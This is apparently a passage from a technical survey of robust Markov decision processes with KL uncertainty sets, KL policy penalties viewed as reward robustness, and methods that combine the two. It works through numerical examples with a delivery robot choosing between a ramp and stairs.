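(Ou and Bi reserve the name "distributionally robust" for models in which the transition probabilities are themselves random and the adversary chooses their distribution. For sets defined by a divergence they regard the two formulations as convertible, and much of the KL literature uses the names interchangeably.)

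Let V(s) be the best robust value from state s onwards. For a rectangular set it satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a { r(s,a) + γ · min over q of E_q[V(s′)] },

where q ranges over the set for s and a. Iyengar proves this by splitting the adversary's choices into the current transition and all later ones. The later choices matter only through the values of the possible next states. Since no choice restricts another, the adversary can make every next state as bad as possible at the same time. The later minimum therefore moves inside the average over s′, where it becomes V(s′).

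This step fails if the choices are linked. Suppose a fault can damage the ramp or the lift, but never both. The recursion would then combine the worst ramp and the worst lift into an environment that cannot occur.

Rectangularity also lets the adversary pick a new distribution each time the robot returns to the same state and action, whereas a real ramp probably has one success rate that the designer doesn't know. Iyengar shows that this difference doesn't change the worst-case value of a stationary policy, which chooses actions in the same way every time it visits a given state, because the adversary's best response to such a policy is also stationary. But if the dynamics are fixed, the best policy may not be stationary. A robot that counts its failures could learn which environment it is in and adapt, and the robust Bellman equation doesn't account for the benefit of doing so.

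### Reducing the adversary's problem to one number

The minimum in the equation ranges over whole distributions, so with a thousand possible next states the search has nearly a thousand dimensions. The Lagrangian argument for a single reward also works here, with V(s′) in place of the reward:

min over q of E_q[V(s′)] = max over b ≥ 0 of g(b), where g(b) = −b log E₀[exp(−V(s′)/b)] − bδ

and E₀ is the average under the nominal model.

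The slope of g shows where the best b lies. Let q_b be the nominal distribution tilted in proportion to exp(−V(s′)/b). Differentiating gives

g′(b) = KL(q_b||P₀) − δ.

As b rises, q_b is tilted less, so the slope of g falls. Therefore g has a single peak, at the value of b where q_b lies exactly at the KL radius δ. This q_b is the adversary's best choice.

For the ramp, with its success rate of 0.9 and a radius of 0.1, four values of b give the following.

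| b | Success rate under q_b | KL(q_b‖P₀) | g(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.015 | 0.674 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.073 | 0.741 |
| 0.88 | 0.743 | 0.100 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.408 | 0.703 |

The worst success rate within the radius is therefore 0.743. The same radius lowers the lift's success rate from 0.6 to 0.378, a larger drop, because the same KL distance changes a probability more when it is near one half. A radius of log 10 or more makes failure on the ramp certain in the worst case, and the peak is then at b = 0.

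Iyengar bounds the work in this search by the number of next states times a logarithm. Finding the ramp's worst value to within 0.001 takes about 14 passes over the next states, up to a constant factor. The result goes back to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003). *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* concludes that KL bounds add robustness "at practically no extra computing cost". That claim applies to planning with a known nominal model, and learning from samples takes considerably more work.

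### Robust value iteration

The algorithm is ordinary value iteration with the adversary's search inserted.

1. Start with any values V(s), such as zero everywhere.
2. For each state and action, find the lowest average of V(s′) over the KL set by searching for the best b.
3. Multiply that average by γ and add r(s,a), which gives a robust score for the action.
4. Set V(s) to the highest score among the actions in s.
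5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values barely change, then choose the highest-scoring action in each state.

Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. If two sets of values differ by at most d in any state, their averages under any distribution differ by at most d, and so do the minima of those averages. Discounting then reduces the difference to at most γd. Iyengar's algorithm stops when a round changes no value by more than ε(1−γ)/(4γ), which ensures that the resulting policy's robust value is within ε of the best.

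Suppose that a failed attempt on the ramp returns the robot to the dock to try again, and that each retry multiplies the later value by 0.9. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0.9V, where V is the value of the dock, so the adversary again lowers the success rate to 0.743. Starting from zero, successive estimates of V are 0.743, 0.915, 0.955, 0.964 and 0.966, converging to 0.967. Under the nominal dynamics, V would be 0.989.

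### A floor inside the set

If the true transition distribution lies in the set for every state and action, the policy's expected return is at least its computed robust value. For a robot that takes the ramp once, the robust value at radius 0.1 is 0.743. A true success rate of 0.8 is 0.044 nats from the nominal one, which is inside the set, and the expected return of 0.8 is above 0.743. A rate of 0.7 is 0.154 nats away, so the guarantee does not apply, and the expected return of 0.7 is below 0.743.

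The worst case then depends on the radius, which Iyengar derives from the number of observations when the uncertainty comes from estimation error. If n samples of a state and action give the estimate p̂, then 2n·KL(p||p̂) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of possible next states minus one. With two outcomes and 95% confidence, the radius is 3.84/(2n). Twenty trials of the ramp give a radius of 0.096, close to the one in the example. A hundred trials give 0.019, for which the worst success rate is 0.836.

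This confidence level applies to one state and action at a time. In an MDP with a thousand such pairs, about fifty of the 95% sets would miss the true distribution, but the floor is guaranteed only if none do. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* instead uses the observed history to build a single confidence region that contains all the unknown parameters with a chosen probability. The floor of the resulting policy holds with at least that probability.

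Setting the radius from the number of observations works when the error comes from sampling. If the simulator's friction model is wrong, a million simulated runs will estimate the wrong probabilities very precisely, and the formula will give a radius near zero. The radius then has to come from real-world data or judgement, and the guarantee covers the real dynamics only if the chosen radius is large enough to include them.

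### A penalty instead of a limit

If the adversary pays b per nat instead of facing a hard limit, the Gibbs formula turns the recursion into

V(s) = max over a { r(s,a) − γb log E₀[exp(−V(s′)/b)] }.

This version needs no inner search because b is fixed in advance. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) recommends it when it is unclear exactly which dynamics belong in the uncertainty set.

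The penalised form also gives a different lower bound on the return. The penalised value is the minimum, over all dynamics, of the return plus the penalty, so the return under any particular dynamics is at least the penalised value minus their penalty. For one attempt on the ramp at b = 1, the penalised value is 0.841. If the true success rate is 0.7, the penalty is 0.154 and the bound is 0.841 − 0.154 = 0.687. If the rate is 0.5, the penalty is 0.511 and the bound is 0.330. The bound falls steadily as the mismatch grows, whereas the hard limit guarantees 0.743 for all dynamics in the set and nothing for dynamics outside it.

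The same recursion arises for someone who trusts the model completely but dislikes risk. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, considers a decision-maker who minimises the average of exp(C/b), where C is the total cost of a run. This is equivalent to minimising the entropic risk of the cost, b log E[exp(C/b)]. Adding a known cost raises this risk by exactly that cost, and the risk of a total equals the risk of its conditional risk given the next state, so the risk of a whole run can be computed one transition at a time. At each transition, the Gibbs formula replaces the risk with an adversary who maximises the expected cost minus a penalty of b per nat of KL divergence from the model. Over a finite run without discounting, the risk-averse decision-maker and the robust one therefore choose the same actions.

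(The formula printed in Osogami's paper multiplies the divergence by the risk parameter, although the paper's own definition of entropic risk requires dividing by it. It also takes the average cost under the nominal distribution, where it should be the adversary's.)

Because the two problems are equivalent, dynamic programming solves the robust problem as efficiently as the risk-averse one. The robust problem also makes b easier to interpret, since there b sets the penalty on the adversary for departing from the model, which is easier to reason about than the curvature of an exponential.

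In the recursion above, the factor γ multiplies the penalty as well as the value, so the penalty per nat of divergence is discounted at the same rate as the rewards. If entropic risk is applied to the whole discounted return instead, the penalty per nat stays constant while the later rewards shrink, so the adversary gradually changes the dynamics less. The two criteria can have different optimal policies. Zhang and colleagues' equivalence result is for the recursive criterion, which applies the risk measure one step at a time. Their risk measure covers only the transitions, and they take an ordinary average over the policy's random actions.

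They also prove this result for a much wider class of penalties. A hard uncertainty set corresponds to a penalty that is zero inside the set and infinite outside it, so a robust MDP with a fixed radius is also a risk-sensitive MDP, but with a different risk measure.

### Transitions that the nominal model rules out

The adversary cannot introduce a lift fire that the simulator omits, whatever the radius or finite penalty per nat. But if the simulator gives the fire a probability of one in a million, the adversary can raise it to about 1.2% with a radius of 0.1.

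When a language model writes a text, the dynamics are deterministic, because each token it chooses is appended to the text so far. A KL set of any radius around these dynamics contains only the dynamics themselves, so the robust MDP is identical to the ordinary one. The adversary can change something only if the dynamics include a random element, such as a user's reply or the output of a tool.

Robust training can even steer a policy towards the omitted faults. Suppose the stairs always lead to a delivery in the simulator but take longer, so a delivery by the stairs earns 0.8. A policy trained in the ordinary way takes the ramp, which is worth 0.9. With a KL radius of 0.1, the ramp's worst-case value falls to 0.743 while the stairs stay at 0.8, so the robust policy takes the stairs. That is sensible if the stairs are reliable, but they may only look reliable because the programmer didn't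 model people blocking them.

Estimated models have the same problem. A transition with a true probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred samples. If it doesn't appear, its estimated probability is zero, and the true dynamics lie outside every KL set around the estimated model, including the one meant to contain them with 95% confidence. Reversing the divergence to KL(nominal||changed) would allow unseen transitions, but the exponential tilt would no longer give the worst dynamics.

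Wasserstein sets avoid this restriction. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, so an adversary can move probability to any state that is close enough. If "delivered" and "failed" are one unit apart, a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 lowers the ramp's success rate to 0.8. It also lowers the stairs' success rate from 1 to 0.9, which gives the stairs a value of 0.72, so the ramp is again the better choice. The KL and Wasserstein radii have different units, so their sizes are not comparable. The designer has to supply a distance between states, which is natural for robot positions but much less so for text.

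### What learning costs

Planning requires a known nominal model, which a learner has to estimate from samples. Theorists measure the difficulty of learning by the number of samples needed to guarantee a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. They usually assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

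For KL sets, the sample complexity bounds also involve p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The learner has to know about rare transitions because the adversary can make them common. Some early bounds grew exponentially with 1/(1−γ). *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* lowers the best previous rate, SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²), with upper bounds that depend on the radius of the KL set.

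| Radius δ | Samples, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Below both (1−γ)² and p_min | SA/((1−γ)³ε²), as in ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Up to 1 | The ordinary rate × (1 + min{exp(δ/p_min), √δ/p_min, 1/p_min} + √δ/(1−γ)) |
| From 1 to log(1/p_min) | The ordinary rate × (1/p_min + exp(δ)/(1−γ)) |
| log(1/p_min) or more | SA/p_min |

With γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and a radius of 0.1, the previous rate was 10,000 times the ordinary one. The new rate is about 64 times the ordinary one, and a lower bound in the same paper is about 11 times. Some increase is therefore unavoidable, but most of the earlier factor came from loose analysis. The upper and lower bounds do not match everywhere, and the gap can be large when p_min is very small.

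Robustness requires no extra samples only if the radius is tiny. With γ = 0.99, the first row of the table requires δ below 0.0001, so the adversary can lower the ramp's success rate from 0.9 to only about 0.896.

At the other extreme, the radius is large enough for the adversary to make any possible transition certain. Putting all the probability on an outcome with nominal probability p requires a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats, so this happens once the radius reaches log(1/p_min). Every action then leads to the worst next state possible under the nominal model. The exact probabilities no longer matter, which makes the problem easier to learn. The learner only has to see each possible transition once, so the number of samples it needs stops depending on ε.

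Access to a simulator that can answer any query is a strong assumption. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* studies a learner that can only act in the nominal environment and observe what happens. The difficulty of learning then depends on the ratio between how often a policy may visit a state under the adversary's dynamics and how often it visits that state under the nominal ones. Suppose the robot reaches a state only after ten unlikely transitions in a row, each with probability 0.1. The learner would see this state only once in ten billion runs, but at radius 0.1 the adversary can raise each probability to 0.257, which makes the state about 12,600 times as common. If the ratio has no bound, learning can become exponentially hard.

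Penalised problems do not necessarily need fewer samples. Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm for a fixed dataset. The recursion contains the logarithm of an average, which is hard to estimate from individual samples, so they learn the average of exp(−V(s′)/b) by regression and then take the logarithm. Their bound on the number of samples contains the square of b·exp(1/(b(1−γ))). This factor is smallest at b = 1/(1−γ), which is also the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99, that is a penalty of 100 per nat. At a penalty of 1 per nat, the exponential alone is e¹⁰⁰ before squaring. They do not know whether this growth is real or an artefact of the proof, but they cite related results that suggest it is real.

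### The charge of over-conservatism

The usual criticism of robust MDPs is that their worst-case environments are implausibly bad. Osogami reports that their optimal policies are often too conservative, and Ou and Bi describe rectangularity as a well-known source of the problem. A rectangular adversary can make every transition as bad as the radius allows at the same time. If a delivery takes ten steps that each succeed with probability 0.9, the nominal success rate is 0.349, but a radius of 0.1 at every step reduces it to 0.051. Real modelling errors rarely make every transition worse together. A slightly wrong friction coefficient, for example, would make some movements harder and others easier.

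Caution also has a price when the model is right, as the reservoir experiment of Affognon and colleagues showed.

The simplest remedy is a smaller radius. At 0.01, each of the ten steps keeps a success rate of 0.855 and the whole delivery succeeds with probability 0.209. The floor then covers fewer environments, so this is an improvement only if the designer has reason to exclude the others. More data can supply that reason, but less readily in large problems, because the confidence radius grows with the number of next states. With a thousand possible next states and a hundred samples, the chi-squared formula gives a 95% radius of about 5.4 nats. The smallest positive probability in an estimate from a hundred samples is at least 0.01, and log 100 is only 4.6, so the adversary could force the worst observed transition every time. (The approximation is poor with so few samples, but it does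 show how quickly a statistically honest set can become useless.)

A penalty makes the adversary concentrate on transitions whose outcomes differ most in value, so the agent is most cautious where the most is at stake. When the robot could retry after a failure, the two outcomes were worth 1 and about 0.9, but the adversary with a hard limit still lowered the success rate to 0.743 because it had no reason to use less than the whole radius. With a penalty of 0.88 per nat instead, the adversary lowers it only to 0.888. Without a retry, failure is much worse, and the same penalty leads to 0.743. If the stakes are very large, making failure nearly certain can again be worth the penalty to the adversary, as in the earlier example with tenfold rewards.

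Others weaken rectangularity. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but must commit to the distributions for all actions in that state before seeing which action the policy takes. Ou and Bi note that this generally gives less conservative solutions. Suppose two identical ramps each have a success rate of 0.9, and the adversary has 0.1 nats to divide between them. If the robot always uses the same ramp, the adversary uses all 0.1 nats on that ramp and the success rate falls to 0.743. If the robot picks a ramp by tossing a fair coin, the adversary does best by using 0.05 nats on each, and the success rate is 0.793. A randomised policy can therefore do better than any deterministic one, whereas with a separate limit for each action some deterministic policy is always optimal.

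Dropping rectangularity altogether would allow the most realistic sets, including those in which one physical parameter affects every transition. But solving a general robust MDP without it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Ou and Bi review proofs of this hardness result and add their own. Some special cases remain manageable. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) limit how many times the dynamics may deviate from the nominal model. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that conditional value-at-risk, roughly the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, corresponds to a worst case with a given budget for modelling errors.

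## The duality argument: a KL penalty on the policy equals a worst case over rewards

A robust MDP requires the designer to specify the possible errors and then solve a harder problem. Other researchers argue that an ordinary KL penalty on the policy already provides a kind of robustness to errors in the reward, even without a specified uncertainty set. A policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty also maximises its worst-case reward over a particular set of altered rewards.

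Ortega and Lee made the argument for single-decision problems in 2014. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended it to MDPs and to a wide class of penalties. Brekelmans and colleagues then worked out which altered rewards the worst case is taken over.

### The limit on the adversary

Consider a single state. A policy π chooses an action with reward r(a) and pays for its divergence from a reference policy, written ref. Its objective is

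E_π[r] − (1/B) KL(π||ref).

The price per nat, previously b, is now 1/B, as is usual in this literature. A larger B therefore means a weaker penalty.

The adversary subtracts a reduction d(a) from the reward of each action, where a negative reduction is a rise. It may choose any reductions that satisfy

E_ref[exp(B·d)] ≤ 1,

where the average is over the reference's actions. The worst case of E_π[r − d] within this limit is exactly the penalised objective. To see why, apply the Gibbs formula with B·d as the reward and a price of 1 per nat. For every policy,

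B·E_π[d] − KL(π||ref) ≤ log E_ref[exp(B·d)].

Within the limit, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the average reduction is at most KL(π||ref)/B. The adversary can therefore never take more than the penalty. It can take exactly that much by choosing

d(a) = (1/B) log[π(a)/ref(a)],

which satisfies the limit because ref(a)·exp(B·d(a)) equals π(a), and these probabilities sum to 1. The equality holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest penalised reward also has the highest worst-case reward.

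Because the exponential is convex, any reductions within the limit average zero or less under the reference policy. The adversary therefore cannot lower the reference policy's average reward, and must raise the rewards of some actions to lower those of others. The reduction for a single action a is always less than (1/B) log(1/ref(a)), and approaches that value only as the adversary raises all the other rewards without bound. In the worst case, the adversary lowers the rewards of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the rewards of those it takes less often.

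The same equality holds over many steps if the limit applies in each state and the dynamics are fixed. Brekelmans and colleagues computed the worst reductions in a small grid world where the agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down, towards the water.

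Husain and colleagues penalize the adversary's changes to the reward instead of limiting them. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty is (1/B)(E_ref[exp(B·d)] − 1), taken at the state where it is largest, so it grows exponentially with the size of the reward cut d.

### Why the best policy is indifferent

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference chooses between them with equal probability, and B = 1. The best penalised policy is the reference times exp(r), rescaled, which gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The worst-case reduction for the better action is log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380, which lowers its reward from 1 to 0.620. For the other action it is log(0.269/0.5) = −0.620, which raises the reward from 0 to 0.620. Both actions now have a reward of 0.620, which is the policy's guaranteed reward.

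| Probability of the better action | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Worst-case rewards of the two actions | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 and 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.412 and 1.609 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 and unbounded | 0.307 |

The two worst-case rewards are equal only for the best policy. If they differ, the policy can increase its penalised reward by moving a little probability towards the action with the higher worst-case reward, so it is not optimal. Ortega and Lee recognised this as a familiar property of equilibria in game theory, where a player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions it mixes. In problems with many steps, the action value Q replaces the reward. The worst reduction is then Q minus the value of the state under the penalised objective, and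 subtracting it from Q removes every action's advantage.

A policy that always chooses the better action guarantees only 0.307, because the adversary can concentrate on lowering that action's reward. No policy can guarantee more than 0.620, because the adversary could set both rewards to 0.620 in advance, and every policy would then earn that.

For the same reason, every policy is optimal for the worst-case reward when the penalty is KL, so Husain and colleagues' proof that the regularised policy is optimal for that reward is weaker than it sounds. In the example, always choosing the worse action would also earn 0.620 under that reward. A calculation in their proof shows that, over many steps, all policies have the same return under a reward of this form. The regularised policy differs from the others because it earns at least 0.620 under every reward in the set, including those under which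 other policies earn less.

B determines how large an error the guarantee covers. At B = 10, the best policy chooses the better action more than 99.99% of the time and is guaranteed 0.931, but only against an adversary that can cut either reward by at most 0.069. At B = 0.1, the adversary can cut a reward by up to 6.9. The best policy then chooses the better action only 52.5% of the time and is guaranteed 0.512, barely more than the reference's 0.5.

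Indifference also depends on every action keeping some probability, which a KL penalty ensures for any action that the reference policy takes. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with another divergence where this fails. With rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the best policy always takes the first action, and the worst-case rewards remain unequal, at 1.05 and 0.95.

### Errors outside the set

Real errors need not respect the adversary's limit. Suppose r is a proxy reward, the one used in training, and d is the amount by which it exceeds the true reward. Rearranging the Gibbs inequality without imposing the limit gives

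E_π[true] ≥ E_π[proxy] − (1/B) ( KL(π||ref) + log E_ref[exp(B·d)] ).

The bound has one term for how far the policy has moved from the reference and another for the proxy's error on the reference's actions. If that error is within the adversary's limit, the second term is zero or negative, which gives the earlier guarantee.

Suppose the two actions with proxy rewards of 1 and 0 have true rewards of 0.4 and 0.1. The errors are 0.6 and −0.1, and at B = 1 the logarithm of the exponential average is 0.310. The policy with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269 therefore earns at least 0.731 − 0.111 − 0.310 = 0.310. Its true expected reward is 0.319.

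The bound holds for any policy, however it was trained, and for any positive B, even one that differs from the penalty used in training. For a policy that always takes the better action, B = 1 gives a useless bound of −0.003, while B = 10 gives 0.400, which matches the true reward to three decimals. A larger B divides the KL by more but puts more weight on the largest errors.

The error term averages over the reference's actions, so in principle we can estimate it before training by sampling from the reference and checking the proxy on those samples. But rare errors can dominate an exponential average. Suppose a language model's proxy reward is exact except for one response in a million, which it overrates by 20. At B = 1, the error term is about 6.2, but a sample of a thousand responses would almost certainly miss that response, giving an estimate of zero. When the errors have a heavy upper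 tail, the average is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Over many steps, both terms become sums over the states the trained policy visits, so checking the proxy only in states the reference usually reaches may miss the errors that matter.

### From a set of rewards to a penalty

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the opposite direction, starting with a set of possible reward errors in each state and deriving the penalty. It proves that a robust MDP with known dynamics and uncertain rewards is a regularised MDP, because any policy's robust value equals its value under the nominal reward with a penalty subtracted in each state. This penalty is the largest average loss that the set allows.

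The simplest case is a ball, which contains every combination of errors whose squares sum to at most the radius squared. The penalty is then the radius times the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. For the actions worth 1 and 0 and a radius of 0.5, always choosing the better one guarantees 0.5, while choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees only 0.146. Randomising brings no benefit until the radius exceeds 1. The KL set led to a different choice because its adversary can penalise concentration more, cutting the better action's reward by up to 0.693, but cannot lower both rewards together, whereas the ball's adversary can lower both by 0.354.

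The theorem also lets the learner subtract a known penalty instead of searching for the worst reward at every update. Derman and colleagues use the theorem to derive a policy gradient that needs samples only from the nominal model.

They recover the KL penalty from a set that differs from that of Brekelmans and colleagues. At B = 1, it allows the reward of each action to fall by at most log[π(a)/ref(a)], independently of the others, or to rise without limit. For the policy with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, this set contains every pair of rewards that are both at least 0.620. It excludes the original reward, under which the second action is worth 0. The set of Brekelmans and colleagues contains all of these pairs as well as the original reward. (Their paper prints Derman and colleagues' interval with its direction reversed.)

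The two sets produce the same penalty because they share the same worst reward. The penalty alone therefore does not determine which rewards the policy is robust to, and the larger set gives the more informative guarantee.

### Entropy bonuses and the missing constant

Many algorithms add a bonus for the policy's entropy instead of penalising its divergence from a reference. One example is soft actor-critic, a widely used method for continuous control. With a uniform reference and finitely many actions, the two objectives differ only by the constant (1/B) log(number of actions), so they have the same best policy.

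The constant does, however, change the robust set. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) derived the set from the entropy version, which has a plain sum over actions where the KL version has an average over the reference:

Σₐ exp(B·d(a)) ≤ 1.

With two actions, leaving both rewards unchanged makes this sum 2, so the original reward is outside the set. An adversary within this limit has to raise every reward. In the earlier example, the worst-case reward of both actions is 1.313, more than either action was worth originally. A stronger penalty makes the set even smaller. If both rewards rise equally, each must rise by at least 0.693 at B = 1 and 6.93 at B = 0.1. Eysenbach and Levine plotted this set and concluded, surprisingly, that more regularisation can make a policy less robust.

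Brekelmans and colleagues traced this conclusion to the missing constant. Subtracting 0.693 from 1.313 gives 0.620, as in the KL version. In their corrected plots, the set contains the original reward and grows as the penalty gets stronger. The correction is sound because the guarantee compares the altered reward with the exact value of the objective, so adding a constant to the objective changes what the guarantee covers. The correction also means that the robust set comes from the divergence, reference and B used to describe a policy, not from the policy itself.

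### An adversary who changes the actions

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) also combines a KL limit with an adversary, but this adversary changes the policy's action probabilities. The learner evaluates a policy π by computing the value of the worst policy π′ that satisfies KL(π′||π) ≤ ε(s) in each state. This worst policy is an exponential tilt of π towards low-value actions, and the learner finds it with the same search over one number as in a robust MDP. For the policy with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary reduce the probability of the better action to 0.521, so the learner records a value of 0.521 instead of 0.731.

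This is meant to guard against estimation error, which can lead a learner to take dangerous actions while it explores. In the theory, the radius shrinks as a power of the number of visits to a state, so the pessimism fades as data accumulate. Smirnova and colleagues prove that the estimated values stay below the exact ones and that the method converges to the optimal policy, although more slowly than policy iteration with exact values.

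The construction has two weaknesses. First, as with deterministic dynamics, a KL ball around a deterministic policy contains only that policy, so the adversary has no effect on a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The adversary affects only policies that randomise, such as the entropy-regularised ones to which Smirnova and colleagues extend the method. Second, their convergence theorem sets the radius to zero in states with fewer visits than average, which are the states where the estimates are least reliable.

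Despite the paper's title, the uncertainty set contains policies, and the theory assumes that the reward function and the dynamics are correct. The theory therefore adds little support for the claim that a KL penalty protects against a wrong reward.

### How much robustness the equality provides

Brekelmans and colleagues describe their set of rewards as specific to a policy. In a single state, the limit on the adversary depends only on the reference and B. Over several states, the general form of their constraint averages over the states that the policy visits, so the adversary can exceed the limit in rarely visited states if it stays below the limit elsewhere. The rewards that the guarantee covers therefore depend on how often the policy visits each state. Applying the limit separately in every state gives a smaller set that is the same for all policies. In Derman and colleagues' version,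 the set depends directly on the action probabilities.

A reward set that depends on the policy is known only after training, so comparing the guarantees of two policies may mean comparing worst cases over different rewards. In a robust MDP, the designer can choose the set from data, as Iyengar does for transition probabilities. The KL reward set instead gets its shape from the penalty formula, and there is no particular reason to expect a faulty reward's errors to match that shape.

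Husain and colleagues tested whether regularised policies cope with a wrong reward. They trained soft actor-critic to swing up a simulated pendulum, adding about 5 to the reward whenever it was −5 or lower. They then measured performance on the original reward. Policies trained with some entropy bonus did better than those trained with none, but too large a bonus lowered performance. Results were similar for a simulated running robot.

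The experiment supports the practical advice more than it supports the theorem. The pendulum's reward depends almost entirely on its angle and speed, so the alteration makes the training reward too high by nearly the same amount for every action in the affected states. The robust set excludes such errors because it never allows all the rewards in a state to fall together. An entropy bonus also makes the learner explore more, which could explain the improvement without any adversary.

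Even for errors within the set, the guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the reference. In the example with B = 1, once the probability of the better action passes about 0.92, the guarantee is below 0.5, which the reference guarantees without any training. The expected proxy reward is still rising at that point, so a rising proxy reward is no evidence that the guarantee is improving. The designer also has to measure the KL and make the penalty strong enough for the errors they expect.

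The argument also assumes that the dynamics are known. The adversary changes the reward for an action in a state, but not how often the policy visits that state. If a wet floor sends the delivery robot down a corridor that it rarely entered in the simulator, both the average reward and the average KL change, and the reward guarantee does not account for this. Derman and colleagues state that policy regularisation accounts for uncertainty in the reward only. For uncertain transitions, they need a penalty that also depends on the value function. However, Eysenbach and Levine claim that maximum-entropy policies have some protection against changed dynamics.

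## The combined approach: a KL limit on the policy and a worst case over the dynamics

A KL penalty on the policy protects against some errors in the reward, and a robust MDP protects against errors in the dynamics. Several research groups combine the two for this reason.

In *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for keeping the policy penalty. They want randomised policies, which suit large or continuous action sets. They want policies to stay near an established safe one in fields such as healthcare and driving. They also expect the penalty to make learning more stable when value estimates contain errors. These reasons have little to do with errors in the simulator's dynamics, which they handle with an explicit adversary.

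### The joint objective

Let the learner pay b per nat for moving away from its reference policy, and let the adversary pay c per nat for moving the dynamics away from the nominal ones. For a run of fixed length without discounting, the combined problem is

max over π, min over P of E Σₜ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − b KL(π||ref at sₜ) + c KL(P||P₀ at sₜ,aₜ) ].

The policy and dynamics divergences are the two terms of the trajectory chain rule, but they have opposite signs in this objective, so no single KL penalty on whole trajectories can produce it. Subtracting such a penalty would let the learner choose favorable transitions along with its actions, and adding it would let the adversary choose the actions along with the transitions.

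The solution applies the Gibbs formula twice at each step, first to the next state and then to the action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − c log E₀[exp(−V(s′)/c)]

V(s) = b log E_ref[exp(Q(s,a)/b)].

The optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(Q/b). As b approaches zero, the combined Bellman equation becomes the penalised robust Bellman equation. As c goes to infinity, the adversary disappears and only the policy penalty remains.

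In the earlier example, the robot chooses between the ramp, worth 0.9 under the nominal dynamics, and the stairs, worth 0.8 with certainty. Its reference policy chooses each with probability 0.5.

| Policy price b | Adversary's price c | Value of the ramp | Probability of taking the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no adversary | 0.900 | 1 |
| 0.1 | no adversary | 0.900 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.753 | 0 |
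| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.753 | 0.385 |

Without an adversary, raising the policy penalty b moves the ramp's probability towards 0.5 but never below it, so the robot never prefers the stairs. With the adversary, the robot prefers the stairs, and b determines how much more likely it is to choose them than the ramp.

The two limits are not fully independent, because the adversary minimises everything in the brackets, including the learner's KL penalty. Suppose an action leads to one of two corridors with equal probability, and the robot can get a reward of 1 in either. In the second corridor, it must depart from its reference policy by 0.5 nats to get that reward. With b = 1, the penalty is 0.5, so the corridors have values of 1 and 0.5. With c = 0.5, the adversary raises the probability of the second corridor to 0.731, even though the reward is the same in both. The adversary is therefore partly increasing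 a penalty that does not affect the reward in deployment. The robust value is still a valid lower bound on the reward, because the KL penalty only lowers it, but the bound is looser than it could be. If the objective has an entropy bonus instead, the robust value includes the bonus and can exceed the reward.

Using KL for both terms also keeps a limitation of KL uncertainty sets, which exclude any transition that has zero probability under the nominal model. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example with two routes. Going right earns 1 immediately, while going left leads through a long chain of moves, each certain under the nominal model, to a reward worth 1.01 after discounting. If each of 100 moves in the chain fails with probability 0.01, the left route is worth only 0.370. Going right avoids this loss and gives up about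 1% of the nominal return. A total variation radius of 0.01 includes these failures, so a robust learner with that set goes right. With a KL term, the learner still goes left for every value of c, because the failures have zero probability under the nominal model.

### An algorithm with a permanent policy penalty

Gu and colleagues' algorithm, DR-RPO, uses KL for the policy and total variation for the dynamics. It learns by acting in the nominal environment, so it has to explore as well as estimate.

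The algorithm assumes a linear MDP. Each state-action pair has d known, nonnegative features that sum to 1, and its transition distribution is a mixture of d unknown distributions weighted by these features. The adversary can move each of the d distributions by up to ρ in total variation. Changing one of them affects every state-action pair that uses it, so the adversary has less freedom than if it could change each pair's transition distribution separately.

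Gu and colleagues also assume a fail state, such as a crash, that earns nothing and that the agent never leaves. The adversary's best move is then to take ρ of the probability from the most valuable next states and give it to the fail state. The lowest average of V(s′) is

max over m of { E₀[min(V(s′), m)] − ρm },

where m is a cap on the values. For the ramp at ρ = 0.1, the best cap is 1 and the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Unlike a KL adversary, this one can use the fail state even where the nominal model gives it probability zero.

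Each episode has five steps, with η = 1/b.

1. Set the policy in each state to the reference times exp(ηQ), rescaled, using Q from the previous episode. Run this policy once in the nominal environment.
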